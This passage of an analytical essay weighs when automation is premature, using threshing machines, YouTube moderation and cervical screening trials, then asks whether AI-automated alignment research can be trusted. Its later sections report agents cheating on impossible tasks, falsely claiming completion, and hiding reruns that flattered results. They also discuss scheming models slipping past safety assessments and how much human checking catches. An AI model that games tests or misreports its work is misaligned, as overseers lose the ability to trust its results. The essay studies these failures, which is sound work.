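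Agents could also help build the missing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. They also suggest training a model to predict new failures from those seen in earlier generations. Hobbhahn expected agents to build tests before they could do research on their own, and he advised researchers to write down in advance well-scoped projects and ways to measure success. With more tests, agents could work on more failures, but somebody would still have to notice a new danger and decide whether the test captured it.

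## What makes automation premature

Automation is premature if the likely harm from a machine's uncaught mistakes outweighs the benefits of using it. An employer can therefore adopt a machine quickly without adopting it too soon. An employer who is short of workers may misjudge whether the benefits outweigh the harm, especially when someone else suffers the harm.

### Adding errors to the adoption rule

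The basic adoption rule compares the wages a machine saves, w × h, with its cost, m, which includes losses from its mistakes. Counting those losses separately helps here, because the buyer may not bear all of them.

Let E be the expected harm from the machine's uncaught errors, whoever suffers it, and let e be the part that the employer takes into account. The employer has a reason to adopt the machine when

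w × h > m + e

but people as a whole gain only when

w × h > m + E

Automation is premature when the machine would be worth using if it made no uncaught errors, but the expected harm from those errors exceeds the gain:

0 < w × h − m < E

Suppose a machine costs 60 and saves labor worth 80, but its uncaught errors cause losses of 50, of which the employer bears 10. The employer gains 80 − 60 − 10 = 10, while everyone together, including the employer, loses 60 + 50 − 80 = 30. If the labor had been worth only 40, the employer would have lost 30 by automating and would have kept using people. A shortage that raises the value of the labor from 40 to 80 therefore leads to premature automation.

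An even worse shortage can make the same machine worthwhile. The employer gains once the labor is worth more than 70, but people as a whole gain only once it is worth more than 110, so adoption is premature between 70 and 110. If the labor were worth 120, people would be better off by 10 in total, despite the machine's errors.

The width of this range is the harm that the employer ignores, E − e, or 40 in this example. An employer who counted the full harm of 50 would wait until the labor was worth 110, so a shortage could not push that employer into adopting the machine too early. This assumes that the saved labor is worth as much to everyone else as to the employer. If a company mainly uses the time to overtake a competitor, other people gain less and the range is wider.

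Employers may ignore harm because it falls on others or because they don't know about it. An employer who will eventually bear the full loss of 50 but has noticed only 10 will also adopt the machine, and will lose a net 30. That employer has a reason to stop once the other losses are discovered, but an employer whose customers bear the losses has no such reason unless the customers complain or leave.

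Because the definition refers to expected harm, whether automation is premature depends on the evidence available at the time of the decision, not on the outcome. If a machine has a 1 percent chance of causing losses of 5,000, its expected harm is 50, although about 99 out of 100 employers who use it will see no damage. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that such a machine was safe to adopt.

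The best alternative to automating now may be to have people do the work, leave some of it undone, or wait for a better AI system. People make mistakes too, so E should include only the harm beyond what the alternative would cause.

An employer who spends 60 on a machine that saves 50 in labor loses 10, even if the machine never makes a mistake. The purchase is merely unprofitable, and the employer can see the loss in the accounts.

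Automation can also produce many errors without being premature, as long as someone catches them. Suppose the employer can pay 9 to check the machine's work, which prevents four-fifths of the losses. Total losses fall from 50 to 10, and everyone together gains 1 instead of losing 30. But the employer's share of the losses falls only from 10 to 2, so its own gain drops from 10 to 9, and a selfish employer would skip the check.

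### Threshing machines and their owners

Few farmers outside the high-wage north of England bought the early threshing machines, which were unreliable. We would expect this if employers pay for a machine's failures, because an unreliable machine has to save more in wages to be worth buying.

Farmers probably bore most of the losses when threshers failed. A farmer who owned both the machine and the grain would have paid for repairs and lost any grain the machine wasted, and could see both losses. This is an inference from who owned what, but it fits the pattern of adoption that Voth and colleagues describe. Southern farmers who bought threshers when the wars made labor scarce were therefore probably right to buy them. But if a machine injured a laborer, the laborer bore much of the loss.

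The machines also put laborers out of work. That was a serious harm, but it happened because the machines worked, so it does not count as an error.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube uses software to look for videos that break its rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the software normally sends what it finds to human reviewers, who clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic began, YouTube kept its reviewers at home. The resulting shortage removed much of the human check on mistakes made by software that was already in use.

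YouTube let the software remove many videos that nobody had reviewed. Limiting the software to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have left more harmful videos on the site.

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, and that software first detected 95 percent of them. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million for the previous quarter. Removals rose by 87 percent, although YouTube's announcement said they had more than doubled. The news site MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals in each quarter, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of videos YouTube reinstated.

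| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removed | about 7 | about 14 |

At least 161,000 of the removals were mistakes, but nobody knows the full number because creators did not appeal about 97 percent of removals. If half of all removals had been mistakes, the total would have been 5.7 million. The true number is probably lower, because creators are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. It could still be far above 161,000, because reviewers would normally have cleared millions of flagged videos, and some creators may not have noticed a removal or bothered to appeal.

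Most of the harm from these mistakes fell on creators and viewers. YouTube probably had more to fear from leaving a harmful video up, because the public would blame the company. The adoption rule predicts premature automation in such situations.

However, YouTube accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety because a missed video there could do the most harm. Removals in these areas more than tripled. To limit the damage from mistakes, YouTube put extra resources into appeals and mostly did not issue strikes, which are penalties against a creator, for videos that nobody had reviewed.

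Whether the change was premature depends on how much harm the additional removals prevented, which these figures do not measure. It seems defensible as an emergency measure, but it would be much harder to defend as a permanent policy, because YouTube could then have used people to prevent many of the mistakes. In August 2020 YouTube wrote that as reviewers became able to return, it was assigning them to the areas where they would have the most impact. This is evidence that YouTube wanted its reviewers back, but YouTube did not say how many decisions they took over again.

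### Cervical screening in Britain

Cervical screening is meant to find abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. Traditionally, a specialist called a cytoscreener searches each slide under a microscope. The work is slow, and British guidelines in the 2000s limited it to five hours a day. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists staffing shortages among the problems that led to automation.

The machines of that time scanned a slide and showed the screener the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells, either 10 or 22 depending on the system. The screener examined the whole slide only if one of these areas looked suspicious.

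Earlier studies had generally found that screeners detected more abnormalities with a machine's help, so a laboratory that trusted those studies could reasonably have bought a machine. But many of the studies used outdated equipment, compared different kinds of slides, or did not confirm the results with biopsies, and manufacturers had sponsored some of them.

A British public research program instead commissioned a randomized trial. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) analyzed slides from 72,837 women between 2006 and 2009, nearly all of them in routine screening in Greater Manchester. It randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading only and the other 48,271 to reading both manually and with a machine. Screeners reading manually did not know which group a slide belonged to, so they could not take extra care when their reading would be compared with the machine's.

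If the two readings of a slide differed, the worse result determined the woman's care. This protected women from errors that only one method made and let the researchers follow up disease that one method had missed. Biopsies then showed which women had precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

The two methods together found 687 such cases. Manual reading found 656 of them and machine-assisted reading found 604, giving machine-assisted reading a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (604 / 656). Machine-assisted reading missed 83 cases that manual reading found, but found 31 that manual reading missed. From these counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative sensitivity is about 0.89 to 0.95. The trial's summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, which is probably a misprint.

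The researchers had decided in advance that machine-assisted reading would be good enough if its sensitivity was less than 5 percentage points below that of manual reading. If manual reading finds 79 percent of cases, as an earlier estimate suggested, machine-assisted reading would find about 73 percent, a drop of 6.3 points. It therefore failed the test, which the researchers had not expected.

A review of the missed cases found that the machine had usually shown the screener the abnormal cells and the screener had overlooked them. Screeners found the assisted work more monotonous, which may have made them less alert. Keeping a person in the process did not ensure that they would notice as much as someone working without the machine.

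One of the two systems did better when it worked without people, marking slides as needing no human review. It marked 22 percent of slides this way and missed only 3.1 percent of disease cases, or less than 1 percent if used only on routine samples. Kitchener and colleagues thought this function deserved further study. Automation may therefore be premature for most of a task but sensible for the easiest part.

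### The price of a missed case

A laboratory that considered only its own costs would have had a reason to buy the machines. With them, screeners could read 60 to 80 percent more slides in a day. At average equipment prices, preparing and reading a slide cost £5.05 to £5.17 with a machine and £5.35 to £5.41 without one, a saving of 24 to 30 pence. But women whose disease went undetected would have been harmed, and some might not have known about it for years.

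Kitchener and colleagues modeled the lifetimes of 10,000 women to compare these costs and benefits. Machine-assisted reading would save about £126,000, but 72 women would develop cancer instead of 69, and 13 would die of it instead of 12. The women would lose 4.5 years of life in total, with future years discounted.

Automation would be premature if a year of life is worth more than about £27,900, the saving for each year of life lost. NICE, which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, used a range of £20,000 to £30,000, so by that measure the decision was close.

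Machine-assisted reading produced slightly fewer false alarms, and when the model also included the distress and unnecessary treatment that false alarms cause, women were better off with automation. But the estimates of distress did not come from the trial, and in other studies British women preferred more sensitive screening even if it meant more false alarms. Kitchener and colleagues urged great caution about this result and recommended against introducing machine-assisted reading.

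A Scottish trial had more favorable results. In *Prospective parallel randomized trial of the MultiCyte™ ThinPrep(®) imaging system*, Palmer, Nicoll and colleagues (2012) assigned 79,366 slides to machine-assisted reading and 90,551 to manual reading. They found that machine-assisted reading was more productive, and found no significant difference in how much treatable disease the two methods detected.

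However, the screeners in the Scottish trial knew which method they were using, and each slide was read by only one method, which makes small differences harder to detect. If they found disease in 1.5 percent of women, about the rate in Manchester, they would have found roughly 1,190 cases in one group and 1,360 in the other. Chance alone could then make the detection rates differ by about 8 percent, so the trial could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in Manchester.

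### What prevented or reversed premature use

Farmers could notice a broken thresher without special checks, but a missed precancer is almost impossible to notice. The laboratory reports a normal result, and a woman under 50 was not due for another test for three years. Kitchener and colleagues found errors that nobody would have known to report by having screeners read the same slide in two ways. This takes extra work, but a laboratory can do it for a sample of slides.

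Appeals let people harmed by an error report it, and they shift some of the burden back to the employer, who has to deal with the complaint. They work only if somebody knows about the error and has a reason to object. YouTube's appeals revealed harmless videos that the software had wrongly removed but not harmful ones it had missed, because creators don't report their own harmful videos. Appeals also take up the time of people who can judge the case, and an employer has too few of them in a shortage. YouTube had to handle nearly twice as many appeals when it had far fewer reviewers than usual.

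When a machine and a person disagree, someone also needs a trusted way to find out which is right. In Manchester, machine and manual readings differed on 1,850 slides. In 317 cases, only the manual reading found a mild abnormality, and the woman also tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Biopsies showed that 15 percent of these women had disease that needed treatment. Without the biopsies, the researchers might have taken the manual findings for false alarms that the machine had avoided.

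A different standard of comparison can change the conclusion. Abbotts and Calvert (2011) reviewed the evidence for a Scottish health agency in *What is the clinical and cost effectiveness of the ThinPrep imager®*. They named differences in this standard as one reason the Manchester trial is hard to compare with an earlier Scottish study.

Evidence prevents premature use only if someone can act on it. A laboratory manager may consider mainly the laboratory's budget, but a national screening authority is also responsible for the women being screened, so it has reason to count nearly all of the harm. It can also refuse a machine that would save money.

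In Britain this restraint has continued despite a severe shortage of cytology staff. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, reports that 60 of 426 cytology-related posts, or 14 percent, are vacant. That share could reach 28 percent within five years as staff retire.

Newer systems apply AI to digital images of the slides. One model predicts that such a system would cut the time for reviewing and reporting a slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0, assuming the system is as accurate as people. The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended AI-assisted reading of these slides for routine use. Scotland has approved it in principle, provided tests first show it is no worse than current practice.

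Not using a machine also has a downside, which grows as the shortage gets worse. England aims to deliver 98 percent of screening results within 14 days but delivered only 89 percent on time in 2023–24, partly because of delays in reading slides. If the alternative is a late reading, a machine that was premature in 2011 might be worth using now even if it were no more accurate than it was then.

IBMS argues that the health service should now introduce AI-assisted reading under controlled conditions, with independent evaluation, instead of doing another preliminary study. IBMS is not entirely neutral, since it reviewed the evidence at a 2024 meeting it held with Hologic, which makes the system in the model. But its proposal would keep people responsible for the results and measure the system's errors in ordinary use.

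Trials also take time. The Manchester trial took more than five years from the start of its contract to publication. A 2005 British review had mostly covered machines that manufacturers had stopped selling by the time of the trial. If a machine changes faster than people can test it, an authority may have to judge the current version using evidence about an older one.

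## Whether automated alignment research can be trusted yet

In the Manchester trial, doctors could take a biopsy to find out whether the machine-assisted or the manual reading was right. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for their most important question, whether a powerful model would do serious harm once people were using it. They can settle many smaller questions nearly as well by running an agent's code, repeating its experiment, or trying its training method on a test the agent has never seen. How far they can trust agents' research depends on how much of it they can check in these ways.

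### How honest agents could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if no agent is scheming. They imagine a company that starts with a trustworthy agent, Agent 0. People and copies of Agent 0 study the next model, Agent 1, and assess its overall safety. If the risk looks low, the company releases Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. The process repeats with each new model, and people hand over more of the work each time.

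Bowkis and colleagues worry more that the company will wrongly believe it has made the next model safe than that it will fail to find a way and know it has failed. Even a small chance of this mistake adds up over many generations. If each assessment independently has a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. One wrong assessment may be enough to undermine later ones, because a scheming agent would then help to assess its successors.

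An assessment can go wrong because researchers have to measure *proxies* for how a model behaves in real use. A capabilities team that wants a model to write better code can measure something very close to that, but an alignment team can only measure things like honesty in staged situations, patterns inside the network, or the behavior of small models it has deliberately made misaligned. These results get harder to interpret as models improve, because a more capable model has more ways to misbehave.

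Researchers also have to combine many results that may share a weakness, like the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example. Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before any testing, that a model is scheming. Ten studies would each clear a safe model every time and a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. The chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is then

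(0.1 × 1/1,024) / (0.1 × 1/1,024 + 0.9)

or about 1 in 9,200.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 20 percent chance the theory is wrong, in which case every model passes every study. A scheming model then passes all ten about 20 percent of the time, and the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is about 2.2 percent. That is 200 times higher than before, even though each study was carried out correctly. Another ninety studies based on the same theory would hardly change that chance, but one equally good study that did not depend on the theory would halve it.

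Anthropic faced this problem in a real overall safety assessment, its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It concludes that severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that pervades a model's behavior is "very unlikely". It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic concludes from each of these alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the four are. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, both the tests of the current models and the good record of the earlier ones could be misleading.

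People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to spot. One is that training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch nine in ten, and 10 subtle errors, of which they catch one in ten. They catch 82 and miss 18. After training on their feedback, the agent makes 9 obvious errors and 9 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 9 of these 18 errors and miss the other 9. Fewer errors get through than before, but reviewers who think they still catch 82 percent will believe that only about 2 remain.

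Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as the revealing file name in the test for scheming. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes and to miss them when they check one another. Agents can produce so many studies that nobody can keep track of what the studies have in common. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

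People currently design most of the measures that agents try to score well on, such as the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's April experiment. If agents begin to design the measures too, a hidden flaw in a measure would affect every study that uses it.

There is some evidence that models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29 percent of samples. People can catch most such behavior fairly easily today, so these figures don't show that false results would survive careful review.

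More human feedback won't fix errors that people cannot see. Bowkis and colleagues think any solution would have to use one of two methods, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't judge, but this is hard to confirm. Or developers could split a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two agents debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller judgments would still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

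### Checking it like ordinary science

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks people can check much of alignment research the way they check other science. He describes three kinds of research, which people judge differently. In capabilities research, they can often just check whether a number went up. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to judge the work by thinking it through, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

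A lot of alignment research is normal science. In the blackmail project, for example, the researchers tested explanations that predicted different results. Carlsmith thinks that if agents can do a huge amount of such work and people can check it, the agents can use it to improve the checking. They could test whether debates expose false claims, study when good behavior on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and look for signs of scheming inside models. People could then use the improved methods to check conceptual research.

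He thinks people could stay involved even when agents do research as well as the best human experts. The agents could keep working while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because people in other fields also need to know whether an AI system's work is good. But he warns that this effort may come too late if progress is very fast. He also has doubts about the methods, since it seems hard to help average crowd workers judge new work in string theory, however much AI assistance they get.

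Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears, since they all want researchers to use experiments to find better ways of checking automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that experts can judge but beginners cannot, or with finished research that a model has not seen, because in both cases somebody knows the right answer. If a checking method helps beginners reach the experts' conclusion, that is evidence the method works.

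Success with beginners is only a proxy for whether the same method would help experts judge something that no expert understands. Carlsmith's approach could therefore reduce, perhaps by a lot, how much of alignment research people can't check for themselves, but the overall safety assessment will probably be the last part that still has to be taken on trust.

### The cost of waiting

Carlsmith still wants to try automating alignment research, mainly because he fears that safety research will otherwise fall behind. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace suggests that it may have already begun to. In November, another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

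Suppose a company's researchers have time to study 10 possible faults before the next model is due, and agents could study another 40 but would miss a quarter of the real faults among them. If nobody would otherwise have studied those 40, the agents' unreliable work would probably make the model safer. But the same work may do harm if the company would have held the model back because it knew so little about the 40, and now releases it because the agents found nothing.

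The danger of delay is therefore a strong reason to have agents look for faults and possible remedies, but a much weaker reason to rely on their reports that a model is safe. The argument from delay also assumes that companies will keep building AI at the same pace. Carlsmith calls restraint on capabilities extremely important and lists a long global pause among the alternatives to automating alignment research, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on such a pause.

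### Research without a score

Agents have done best in alignment research when they had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how they do without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. Researchers who had written those papers, and so knew the questions very well, graded the results.

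One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. David Africa, who proposed the list of properties that make research easy to automate, was one of the graders. The other question was how to detect when the data a model receives is no longer the kind it is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and processors for its experiments.

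The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents' main weakness was judgment. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. They then presented these weak negative results as real findings. An alignment team that relied on such an agent could abandon a good idea because of one bad test.

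Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewer's record is promising for automated checking, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented data. Owen and Bye (2026) reported worse results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method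 didn't improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. Both also made their methods seem newer and more useful than they were. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which used up some of the time agents are supposed to save.

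The agents' different goals may explain the difference, though with so few runs this is only a guess. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a number and could do so by luck, which is also how Chen and colleagues' agents most often cheated. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers instead, and tended to hedge too much.

Neither study shows that agents can't do open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so the model was probably not the main problem. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did not match the published method's results even though they seemed to have already learned the method.

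More recent models have not clearly solved this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so these results could soon be out of date. Tests are also improving. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 open scientific problems and grades the integrity of their work separately from their progress.

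### What outsiders can verify

If a company relies on research by AI agents to declare a model safe, outsiders may want to check the conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the best test so far of whether they can.

In *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher.

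This agreement will become less reassuring as models improve. If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, someone has to notice when it acquires them. Kinniment and colleagues report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

The review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

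METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after a much closer review of Anthropic's August argument on the same subject, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July.

Outsiders' access is improving. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could say whether those conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Other people have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR says that much of it had several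 plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and readers could tell a careful investigator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR, which does such investigations, but her proposal would also make it easier to criticize METR.

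Preparing for outside review sometimes exposes an error. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the agent missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's review, and found a fourth incident in them.

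Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so the search required automation. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

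### How much checking is enough

People can rarely check everything. Checking the 1,601 methods from the August experiment for an hour each would take one person 40 working weeks, and few teams could spare a senior researcher for that long.

A random sample takes much less time. If a fraction p of the results is defective and reviewers recognize a fraction d of the defects they look at, the chance that n reviews reveal at least one defect is

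1 − (1 − p × d)^n

AI systems confirmed cheating in 2.4 percent of the August attempts. The table uses that as the defect rate and shows how many reviews are needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect, again assuming each review takes an hour.

| Share of defects that reviewers recognize | Reviews needed | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 124 | 3 |
| Half | 249 | 6 |
| One in ten | 1,247 | 31 |
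| None | No number is enough | – |

A few weeks of checking can reveal a lot about work on a crisp task, because reviewers recognize most defects. On a hard-to-supervise task, they may recognize almost none, so finding no defects in a sample would provide almost no evidence that the work is sound.

Reviewing a sample of results can also reveal that defects exist but miss most of them. Even with perfect reviewers, 124 reviews would find only about 3 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating. Showing that serious defects are very rare would take a much larger sample. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 result in 1,000 is defective, perfect reviewers would have to check 2,995 results and find no defects, and the agents produced fewer results than that.

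A company that only needs a few good methods can avoid most of this work. Checking the top three methods for each of the ten alignment failures would take 30 hours, and the company could discard the rest. Only one confirmed case of cheating had reached the top three. This shortcut doesn't work for an overall safety assessment, which depends on all the evidence, including the many tests that found nothing.

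The formula is useful only if someone knows what share of defects reviewers recognize, which researchers can estimate by planting errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in papers and another team, with help from other agents, tries to find them. If the second team finds 10 of 20, it recognizes about half of the errors of that kind. It may do much worse on errors that nobody thought to plant.

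### Where handing over work is defensible now

Companies can already justify having agents do most of the programming and running of experiments that people have specified, even accounting for the likely harm from uncaught errors. Mistakes in this work are often visible, and experiments are easy to rerun. People should still read the parts that determine the result, such as the scoring rule and everything the tested model can see.

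Letting agents search for training methods is also defensible when people choose several good tests, hide at least one from the agents, and reproduce the best results themselves. If a bad method gets through, the company can still catch it when testing the finished model, unless the same agents design and interpret those tests.

Agents can choose the next experiment within a project, since a bad choice usually wastes only time and computing power. But given what happened in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a person should check how an agent tested a promising idea before the team abandons it because of a negative result.

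Imperfect agents are still worth using for monitoring and auditing, but it is dangerous for a company to treat an agent's failure to find a problem as proof that none exists. Planted cases can show how much the agent misses. People should separately check that it searched all the relevant records, because Anthropic's first search did not.

Nobody should yet rely on an agent's own account of what its research shows. Owen and Bye's agents left out facts that changed the meaning of their results, and someone who read only the write-ups would not have known. An agent can write the first draft, but a person has to check the important claims against the experiment records.

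An agent's choice of research questions is harder to judge. A poor choice does no immediate damage, but it can leave a dangerous fault unstudied, and people may not notice for a long time. Agents can usefully suggest questions, including ones that people have overlooked. But it is too early to let them decide how a team divides its effort, because experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are better and there is little evidence that agents choose well.

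Handing the overall safety assessment over to agents would be premature now. An error could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and reviewers may be unable to recognize it. A company can instead have people do the assessment and delay the release if they need more time. Agents can still help by criticizing the assessment, as Claude did in a review that Anthropic included in its August report. A person can check a gap that an agent points out in the argument, but has no comparable way to check an agent's report that there are no gaps, especially when the agent is a close relative of the model under assessment.
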